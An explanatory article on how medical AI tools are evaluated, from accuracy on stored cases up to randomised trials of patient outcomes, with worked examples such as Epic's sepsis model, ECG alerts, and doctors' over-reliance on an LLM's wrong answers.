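# Testing medical AI by what happens to patients: outcomes, randomised trials and benchmarks

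## What counts as evidence that a medical AI tool works

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose, monitor or advise patients, usually after learning patterns from large numbers of earlier cases. Doctors and nurses use it at work, and many people use it at home without a doctor. A tool is worth having if patients get better care or recover more often because of it. The easiest of several ways to test this is to run the software on old cases and count the right answers. The most demanding is to follow patients, some with the tool and some without, and compare how many recover, fall ill again or die. Many tools do well on old cases, but far fewer have been shown to help patients, partly because few researchers have checked.

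### Four kinds of tool

Image readers analyse scans, slides or photographs for signs of disease. A typical one marks spots on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, for a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) to check. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

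Risk alerts calculate how likely a patient is to have or develop a problem, and warn staff when the figure is high. One alert, at a hospital in Taipei, uses the electrocardiogram (ECG), a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, to identify patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly.

Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who still makes the decision. In newer systems the advice comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read notes and answer in ordinary language. A doctor with a puzzling case might type in the symptoms and test results and get back a list of possible diagnoses.

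Patient chatbots, such as ChatGPT Health, answer patients directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

Medical AI tools differ in how many professionals check their output before it affects a patient. When software marks a mammogram, a radiologist and usually a second doctor review it before anyone treats the patient. A chatbot's answers may reach people without any professional checking them, so researchers have to test what ordinary people do with those answers.

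### From stored cases to patient outcomes

The lowest level of evidence is accuracy on stored cases. Researchers run the tool on old records and compare its answers with the known correct ones. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when a disease is rare. In an example from *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a condition appears in 5% of patients' notes, so a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every case.

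The next level of evidence is how clinicians perform with the tool, often on test cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through standard diagnostic cases, some with an LLM and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a small difference compared with the spread of scores within each group. The trial dates from 2024 and today's models are stronger, but it illustrates why doctors and software need to be tested together, since a strong model does not guarantee that doctors using it will perform well.

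Process measures come third and describe the care that patients got, such as a correct prescription or a completed test. Patient outcomes are at the top and describe what happens to patients' health, such as recovery, complications, hospital admission or death. Abulibdeh and colleagues also count quality of life and the ability to carry on daily activities as outcomes. They treat length of stay as a process measure unless it is tied to a clinical event, because a hospital can send people home sooner without their being any healthier.

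A proxy is anything researchers measure in place of the patient outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to measure, or happens more often. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy measured in the patient, such as a tumour found early, that is meant to predict the outcome.

Radiologists have a finer scale, which Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with six levels, in this order: whether the software works technically, its accuracy, its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, its effect on treatment, its effect on the patient, and its cost to society. Developers can also run a tool silently on live patients, with its output hidden from the staff. This catches technical faults that a test on old records would miss. But clinicians cannot act on a prediction they never see, so silent running cannot show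 whether the tool changes decisions, timing of treatment or outcomes (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

### Structure, process and outcome

The distinction between care and its results is older than medical AI and goes back to a 1966 paper by the physician Avedis Donabedian, reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*. Donabedian described three things that an assessor of care can examine. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, and the qualifications and organisation of staff. Process is what clinicians do, from taking a history to choosing and carrying out a treatment. Outcome is recovery, restored function and survival.

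A hospital that buys an AI image reader changes its structure, in Donabedian's sense. The tool's accuracy on stored cases arguably also counts as structure, because it is a property of the equipment and no patient has yet received any care. Donabedian noted that structure is concrete and easy to check, but that its link to process or outcome is often not well established. Anyone who infers from a tool's accuracy that patients will benefit is relying on that link.

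Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care, since hardly anyone disputes the value of recovery and survival, but he was equally firm about their limits. The outcome has to suit the disease, so survival is a poor test of care for a condition that cripples but does not kill. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show which step in the care went wrong. Process measures are better for locating the fault and for answering the narrower question of whether clinicians are applying what is already known to be good care. However, they depend on someone's judgement of what good care is, which may be mistaken or out of date.

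### One alert at every level

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested the Taipei alert on 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not heart specialists. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The software estimates from the ECG whether it is 50% or lower, which the trial counted as low. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can then confirm or rule out a low ejection fraction. The software scored the ECGs of two groups of patients, but only one group's doctors got an on-screen warning when it flagged a high risk.

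| Level | Measure | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | Sensitivity / specificity | 72.4% / 89.1% | – |
| Clinician performance | Flagged patients sent for a scan who proved to have a low ejection fraction | 34.2% | 20.2% |
| Process measure | All patients who had a heart scan | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Process measure | Flagged patients who had a cardiology consultation | 29.3% | 23.5% |
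| Surrogate endpoint | New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Patient outcome | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |

On stored cases, the software flagged about 72 of every 100 patients with a low ejection fraction and wrongly flagged about 11 of every 100 without one. The second row is the closest the trial comes to testing clinician performance. Doctors who saw the alert ordered no more scans than those who didn't, but found more patients with weak hearts. They scanned 231 of their 629 flagged patients and found 79, while the doctors without the alert scanned 248 of 583 and found 50. So the alert seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan. The figures on consultations are weaker evidence because Tsai and colleagues decided to examine them after seeing the data.

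The alert led to about four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients and no detectable change in deaths. It could still be useful, because earlier research links early treatment of a weakly pumping heart with better outcomes, which is the reason for using the diagnosis as a surrogate. Thirty days is also a short time for such treatment to save a life, and the researchers chose the size of the trial to detect a difference in diagnoses. Still, someone who stopped at the fifth row would think better of the alert than someone who also read the sixth.

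### Why chance should decide who gets the tool

Donabedian warned that many things besides care affect an outcome, and that a fair comparison must hold them constant. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) does this by using chance to decide which people or groups use the tool, so that other differences average out.

A worthless tool can appear to save lives if doctors choose which patients it is used on. For example, a ward might have 100 sturdy patients, of whom 4 will die whether or not the tool is used, and 100 frail patients, of whom 20 will. If doctors use the tool mostly on the sturdier patients, the group with the tool might have 75 sturdy patients, of whom 3 die, and 25 frail ones, of whom 5 die. The group without it would then have 25 sturdy patients, of whom 1 dies, and 75 frail ones, of whom 15 die. The tool would appear to have halved the death rate, with 8 deaths against 16. If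 a coin toss decided who got the tool, each group would have about 50 sturdy and 50 frail patients and about 12 deaths, so the tool would no longer appear to help.

Statisticians can correct for frailty if someone recorded it, but random assignment also balances factors that nobody recorded, such as how worried the family was or how carefully the patient takes pills.

In the Taipei trial, Tsai and colleagues randomly split the possible hospital record numbers in half and assigned each patient to a group by their number. The two groups were similar, with an average age of 59.9 and 45.4% men in both. Diabetes affected 21.8% of patients in the alert group and 22.5% in the group without the alert.

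Random assignment protects a comparison only if researchers compare the whole groups that chance created. Hill and colleagues ran a trial of software that picks out people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so that clinics can invite them for a test. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, reports that 5.63% of all the high-risk people in the software group were diagnosed with this or a related rhythm problem, against 4.93% of the high-risk people in the other group. Among those in the software group who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. Comparing 9.41% with 4.93% makes the software look about twice as good as ordinary care, but it compares people who came for a test with a group that also includes people who would not have come. Those who came may well have had more symptoms or more reason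 to worry.

### Reading the numbers

Trial reports often give such results as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In the group with Hill's software, the odds of a diagnosis were 5.63 to 94.37, or 0.0597. In the other group they were 4.93 to 95.07, or 0.0519. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 1.15. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Trials that follow patients over time commonly use the hazard ratio, which is interpreted in much the same way but compares how fast events occur in the two groups.

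Coin tosses do not produce perfectly equal groups, so part of any difference may be luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The interval around Hill's odds ratio of 1.15 runs from 0.77 to 1.73, so the results are consistent with the software lowering the odds of a diagnosis by 23%, raising them by 73%, or anything in between.

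Researchers judge statistical significance by the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect. They conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which for a ratio usually means that the 95% interval excludes 1. Hill's p-value was 0.486, so if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. McKinney and colleagues warn that a p-value below 0.05 does not prove a difference to be real, large or important to patients, and that in a big enough sample even a trivial difference will be significant.

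A trial of another ECG alert from Taiwan, which warns doctors of patients at high risk of dying, shows why the confidence interval matters. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that, among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those with the alert died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of those without it. That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be a large gain for a cheap piece of software. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the result is only just significant, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, the hazard ratio for death was 1.00, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.17. The intervals overlap, and a death rate lower by a tenth would fit both trials, so they don't show that one alert saves lives and the other does not. "No significant difference"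 means only that a trial failed to detect an effect, and there may still be one.

### The levels that matter most have the least evidence

Most research falls near the bottom of this scale, although patients care about the top. Of the 1,357 devices on the American market, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 to a registered trial and 3 to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome. These are probably undercounts, because they found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries left out. Published papers show a similar but milder pattern. Among the newer papers on AI tools sold in Europe for reading medical images, Antonissen and colleagues found that 57% dealt with diagnostic accuracy and about 24% with anything higher on the scale. The latter share had barely changed in three years.

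The evidence for language models is thinner still. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 studies, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and 19 were randomised trials. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) covers 177 studies of models that combine several types of medical data. Most claimed some value beyond good predictions, but none had tested its model prospectively, on new patients as they arrived.

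Researchers who want to measure outcomes that matter more to patients face a trade-off that McKinney and colleagues describe. The measures they can most clearly attribute to the software, such as whether a doctor accepted its suggestion, tend to mean little to a patient. It is hard to isolate the software's effect on an outcome as important as death, because so many other things influence it.

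## Why an accurate tool may not help patients

A correct answer from a medical AI tool can help a patient recover only if the clinician doesn't already know the answer, sees the tool's output, and believes it enough to act on it. There must also be a treatment that works. A test on stored cases measures only whether the answer is correct, so a tool can do very well on such a test and still not help patients recover.

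### How the losses multiply

Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 hospital patients are heading for a serious complication. A tool correctly flags 90% of them, which is 900 patients. Clinicians see 80% of the flags (720 patients) and act on half of those they see (360). Treatment prevents the complication in 30% of the people who get it. The tool has then spared 108 patients, or about 11% of the original 1,000:

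0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.108

Raising the tool's accuracy from 90% to 99% would spare about 11 more patients, while getting clinicians to act on 75% of the flags they saw, instead of 50%, would spare 54 more. When a tool is already accurate, the bigger gains usually come from improving the later steps.

Even 11% is too high, because the example assumes that clinicians had not spotted any of these patients themselves. If they would have treated half of the 360 anyway, only 54 can be credited to the tool. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which take up staff time and expose healthy people to treatment they don't need.

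### An alert for sepsis that doctors already suspected

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics improve the odds of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would get 50%. Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one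 patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight of them to find one case. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

Much of the gap came from how Epic and Singh's team defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital or a patient, but did not call its analysis wrong.

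In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were recorded. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the AUC was 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood that they order when they suspect a serious infection. The model seems to have based its risk scores on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as tests and treatments, so by the time its predictions were accurate, the doctors no longer needed them.

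Epic brought out a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the old version. It was still 80% to 90% when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so the new version does appear to give doctors new information. False alarms remain a problem, since at a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the new version saves lives.

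The AUC also depends on which scores are used to calculate it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 86% for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 62% when they counted every score separately. A nurse sees one score at a time and can't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so 62% is probably closer to the experience of using the model.

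The first version of Epic's model may have helped patients despite its mediocre accuracy. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in one emergency department. In one group, staff saw the alert and a pharmacist was also notified. Patients in that group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* confirms that the alert came from Epic's model. The trial was small and took place in a single hospital, and the pharmacists may explain much of the benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to reject a tool on its AUC alone, because a mediocre alert can be useful if it prompts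 someone to act sooner.

### Flagged but not treated

In one well-documented case, an accurate model did not help patients at a children's hospital in Nashville. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicts which young patients will develop a blood clot in hospital. The model had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%. The trial covered 17,427 hospital stays and randomly assigned about half of them to use the model. In that half, a specialist reviewed the patients the model flagged and advised their doctors on whether to give a drug that prevents clots.

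| Step, in the group with the model | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| The model flagged a high risk | 974 |
| A specialist reviewed the record | 490 |
| The specialist recommended the drug | 287 |
| The patient's doctors started the drug | 74 |

About half of the flagged patients were lost at the first step because the specialists did not work on weekends or holidays. The specialists then ruled out 203 patients for whom the drug was unsuitable, for instance because of a bleeding risk or an upcoming operation. The patients' own doctors turned down three-quarters of the remaining recommendations. Their reasons included that the child was about to go home, so they may often have been right.

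Clots developed in 0.9% of stays with the model and 0.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This result is very weak evidence about the drug or the model. In the comparison group, 5.4% of flagged patients developed a clot. At that rate, even a perfect drug could have prevented only about four clots among the 74 treated patients. Walker and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of about 30 clots.

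*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials. One tested a system that identifies people with atrial fibrillation who are at high risk of a stroke. Doctors who had the system did not start more patients on the blood thinners that prevent strokes than doctors without it.

### When doctors believe a wrong answer

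Doctors can't simply follow the software more often, because some of its answers are wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how well doctors tell good advice from bad. They built CORA, a system that uses an LLM to answer questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook to back up its answers.

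In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer with its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. This gave 736 pairs of decisions, before and after help. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 of the 46 physicians improving and one getting worse.

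| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

CORA's help was followed by 110 corrections and 23 new mistakes. That is a net improvement, but in a clinic each of those 23 mistakes would affect a patient whose doctor had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. The passages are meant to prompt such corrections. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no passage seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 when one did. A passage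 can be about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

The study had no group that simply took a second look at the questions or looked them up in a textbook, so some of the 110 corrections behind the gain in accuracy might have happened anyway. The finding about wrong advice is based on just 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not control which wrong answers came with convincing passages, so those questions may have been harder to begin with. They used Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a clinic could run on its own computers but that is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be just as persuasive.

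Chanda and colleagues recommend that researchers report separately on cases where the doctor and the software disagree, especially those where the software is wrong. This seems right, because average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

### Predicting a bad outcome without preventing it

The last step is treatment, and some problems have no good treatment. Hospitals can predict fairly well which patients will return within a month, sometimes with just a simple checklist. Donzé, John and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, used a score based on six facts about each patient to identify 1,386 people at high risk in four Swiss hospitals. For half of them, chosen at random, a nurse went through their medicines, taught them about their illness, planned an early visit to their family doctor, and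 phoned them twice after they went home. Within 30 days, 21% of these patients had died or made an unplanned return to hospital, compared with 19% of those who got usual care.

Patients in both groups were chosen by their score, so this tested the extra care, not the score, and the care failed. A trial in Singapore, *Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, also found no significant fall in readmissions among 840 patients at very high risk who got follow-up from a team of specialists. A hospital that replaced its checklist with a far better AI model would still need a way to keep these patients well.

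*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Wales of software that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year. Thirty-two general practices began without the software and received it in a random order. Once practices had it, emergency admissions across the 230,099 patients rose by 1%, outpatient visits by 5%, and the cost of care by £76 per patient. The practices could decide for themselves what to do for the patients ranked at highest risk, and many used the ranking mainly to meet the terms of a payment scheme. Doctors who are told that a patient is at risk may look harder for problems, find more, and refer more people to hospital.

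Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have a similar record. They don't need AI, because a computer only has to detect a change in a routine blood test. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pools the results of earlier studies, suggests that the alerts are unlikely to cut deaths by even a tenth and that more patients get dialysis when they are used. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes with the alerts. The three randomised trials found less benefit, and in one of them more patients died in the non-teaching hospitals that used the alerts.

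### When accuracy is enough

These failures support Donabedian's view that outcomes are the "ultimate validators" of care, because a test on stored cases would have revealed none of them. But an outcome trial tests the software together with the staff, their working hours and the treatment they can offer. The outcome in Nashville did not improve despite a good model, whereas Tarabichi's trial found an improvement with a fairly poor one. Anyone deciding whether to fix the software or the way a ward uses it also needs to measure the steps between the software's output and the patient's outcome.

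An outcome trial would sometimes be a waste of time. Suppose doctors already use a slow, expensive test to find patients with a disease, and trials have shown that treating those patients saves lives. A new AI tool finds the same patients from a cheap scan. If doctors then give them the same treatment just as promptly, there is no reason to expect a different result. A new trial would take years and would mostly confirm what the earlier trials showed about the treatment.

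This argument is sound if the new tool finds the *same* patients, not just the same number. If each of two tests finds 80 out of 100 sick people, they may have as few as 60 of those people in common. Researchers can check this by running both tests on the same people and comparing each person's results. Han and colleagues suggest that, for comparing accuracy, such paired studies may suit image readers in radiology better than randomised trials. Paired studies don't work for software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, because the doctor usually removes a growth on finding it, so nobody can look for it again.

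Software for colonoscopy helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But Hersh, in *More Evidence That We Need More Evidence for AI Interventions*, describes a review of trials in which doctors using the software removed more harmless growths and did not find more of the advanced adenomas. In a further trial, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it. Many small adenomas never become cancer, so the proven benefit of removing dangerous growths may not extend to the extra ones the software finds. The case for following patients grows stronger the more a new tool changes who gets treated.

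Other tools, such as software for writing up notes, aim only to save time or money. It would be unreasonable to demand that they also improve patients' health, but someone still has to measure whether they save time. Of the 52 trials in Han's review that reported how long the work took, 18 found that AI made it significantly faster and 13 found that AI made it slower. All five radiology trials in this group found that AI saved time, while 12 of the 32 in gastroenterology, most of them trials of colonoscopy or similar examinations, found that the work took longer.

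A time-saving tool must also leave patients no worse off, since the harm from a note that omits an allergy could far outweigh the minutes saved. Researchers can check this with a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Only five of the 86 trials used that design.

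## Why patient outcomes are hard to track

Whatever design a trial uses, researchers have to find out what happened to each patient. Scoring software on stored cases takes minutes because the right answers are already on file. In a trial, patients may recover, see another doctor, move away or die after leaving the clinic, without the researchers hearing of it.

### Choosing the event and starting the clock

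Researchers must choose which event to count and how long to follow patients. A short follow-up misses late benefits, as the 30-day follow-up in the Taipei heart alert trial may have. Following patients for longer captures more events, but more of them are unrelated to the tool, and researchers lose track of more patients.

When follow-up starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a sepsis alert usually goes off on a patient's third day in hospital. If researchers count 30 days from the alert for patients who had one, and 30 days from admission for everyone else, the alert group leaves out anyone who died before an alert could go off. The alert would seem to save lives even if nobody read it. For researchers who can't run a trial, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends writing down the trial they would have run, including who is eligible, when follow-up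 starts and what counts as the outcome, and then copying it as closely as possible with existing records.

Some events also require a judgement about cause. A patient may return to hospital because of a careless discharge, or because of an illness that no care could have prevented. *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* compares readmitted patients by their predicted risk of readmission. The odds that a readmission was potentially preventable were 6.6 times as high in the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk (3.2% on average) as in the third with the highest (18.7% on average). The estimate is rough, with an interval from 3.4 to 12.8, but it suggests that a tool aimed at the patients most likely to return may pick out the readmissions that are hardest to prevent. That may partly explain why extra nursing didn't help the high-risk patients in the Swiss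 trial.

A randomised trial can avoid judging whether the tool affected each patient. If patients were assigned at random and the group with the tool has clearly fewer readmissions, the tool probably caused the difference, even if nobody can identify the patients who avoided readmission because of it. But unrelated readmissions add noise, so the trial has to be larger.

### Finding the patient again

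Researchers have several ways to learn what happened after a visit, and each tends to miss different people.

| Method | Good for | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | Symptoms, and care received anywhere | People don't answer, or misremember dates and diagnoses |
| The hospital's own records | Events inside the hospital, at low cost | Care received elsewhere and deaths at home are missing |
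| Linked registries, such as those for deaths or cancers | Major events across a whole region | Entries arrive late, some records fail to match, and many places have no registry |
| Patient questionnaire | Pain, daily activities, quality of life | Sicker or busier people don't reply, and answers depend on memory and mood |
| Expert adjudication | Cause of an event, and whether care contributed | Experts disagree, and can judge only what someone wrote down |

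After researchers have found the patients, a panel adjudicates the outcomes by reading each file and deciding, for example, whether a death was due to sepsis. The panel should not know which patients' care involved the tool, since a doctor who believes in the software may read an ambiguous file in its favour.

Telephone follow-up, which researchers used in a trial of decision support in Kenyan clinics, suits places where patients use many providers and records are patchy. But researchers can't tell whether someone who doesn't answer is back at work or in another hospital. If staff phone 100 patients and reach 80, of whom 8 are still ill, the failure rate among those reached is 10%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 20 have all recovered, to 28%, if none have.

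When hospital records miss an event, the patient appears to have stayed well. Suppose 20% of patients treated without an AI tool return to any hospital within a month, compared with 16% of those treated with it. The researchers see only their own hospital's records, which miss 30% of the returns. If the records miss the same share in both groups, the measured rates are 14% and 11.2%. The measured benefit is 2.8 percentage points instead of 4, but the tool still appears helpful. But the tool might also prompt staff to tell patients to come back to the same hospital if they feel worse, so that the records miss only 10% of returns in that group. The measured rates would then be 14% without the tool and 14.4% with it, making a helpful tool appear slightly harmful.

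So researchers should worry more about missing events unevenly between groups than about how many they miss overall. Randomisation doesn't prevent this imbalance, because it arises after patients have been assigned to groups.

Death is the easiest event to define, but many hospital studies count only deaths before discharge. If a hospital starts sending dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, its recorded death rate falls even though nobody lives longer. Using a death registry would correct this, as would counting all deaths within a fixed number of days, wherever they occur.

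### When a tool finds more disease

Detection bias arises when one group has more recorded disease because its members were checked more thoroughly. It is a particular problem for medical AI because many tools are designed to find disease. In the Taipei trial, counting the extra diagnoses as new illness would make the alert appear to damage patients' hearts.

Survival figures are even more misleading. In an invented example, two equally healthy groups of 1,000 people each are followed for five years. In each group, 10 people have a dangerous cancer, and 5 of them will die of it in that time, whatever anyone does. The second group's doctors use an AI tool that also finds 10 growths that would never have caused harm.

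| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed with cancer | 10 | 20 |
| Deaths from cancer within five years | 5 | 5 |
| Five-year survival among those diagnosed | 50% | 75% |
| Cancer deaths per 1,000 people | 5 | 5 |

The survival rate has risen from 50% to 75%, but nobody has lived longer. Ten people have also had a cancer diagnosis, and probably treatment, that they didn't need.

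Early detection can produce the same illusion even when none of the growths it finds are harmless. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 70. If her symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, she survives for three years after diagnosis. If software finds the cancer at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she survives for seven. She then counts as a five-year survivor, but the only change is that she has been a cancer patient for four more years.

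Trials can avoid this problem by counting deaths among everyone randomly assigned to each group, starting from the day of assignment rather than the diagnosis, as in the last row of the table. This takes many people and many years, because most people never get the disease. For breast screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls long-term follow-up of deaths and interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, the most valuable thing the field could produce in the next five years. Interval cancers are a useful intermediate measure because they appear sooner than deaths, and a tool that only detects more harmless growths will not reduce them.

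### A moving target

The natural way for a hospital to check whether an installed prediction model still works is to compare its predictions with what happened to patients, but two things change the result of this comparison over time.

One reason is drift, which happens when patients or medical practice change and the patterns a model learned from old records stop holding. A hospital may open a cancer ward or replace a blood test. The definition of the event being predicted can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016, replacing general signs of inflammation with organ damage. Models that had learned the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

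A model's own success also makes outcomes hard to track. If an alert prompts a treatment that works, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the alert counts as a false alarm. In an invented example, a model monitors 100 patients on a ward. It flags 20, of whom 12 will deteriorate unless staff intervene. Of the 80 it doesn't flag, 4 will deteriorate. When staff can see the alerts, they treat all 20 flagged patients and prevent 9 of the 12 deteriorations.

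| | Alerts hidden | Alerts seen and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deteriorated | 12 | 3 |
| Flagged, and did not | 8 | 17 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorated | 4 | 4 |
| Not flagged, and did not | 76 | 76 |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorated | 60% | 15% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who were flagged (sensitivity) | 75% | 43% |
| All patients who deteriorated | 16 | 7 |

The patients and the model are the same in both columns. The model scores far worse on the usual measures, even though deteriorations have fallen by more than half. If the treatment had worked every time, no flagged patient would have deteriorated and the model's sensitivity would have been zero.

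In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that seemed correct was about 65% too low. They warn that a hospital relying on such figures might alter or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

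A model can also look more accurate than it is. During a ventilator shortage, doctors might reserve ventilators for patients who are predicted to do well. A patient whom the model wrongly marks as hopeless then gets no ventilator and dies, which makes the prediction correct. The Epic Deterioration Index, a score for hospital patients from the company behind the sepsis model, has a milder version of this problem. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the index predicts any of four events: death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient suddenly gets worse. If a hospital sends that team whenever the score is high, the alert causes one of the events it predicts.

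Retraining the model on recent patients, the usual remedy for drift, can make things worse. A model trained on the right-hand column of the table would learn that only 15% of patients of the flagged kind deteriorate. It might stop flagging them, and staff might then stop treating them. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* reports that a simulation study at Mount Sinai found this sort of decline after retraining. Other models can also be affected, because an alert that prevents sepsis also prevents some deaths from it, which distorts the records that someone might later use to build a model to predict death.

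### Hiding the alert from some patients' doctors, by chance

The most direct remedy is a short randomised trial in routine use. For a few weeks or months, the model scores every patient, but only the doctors of randomly chosen patients see its alerts. The other patients form the control group and get ordinary care.

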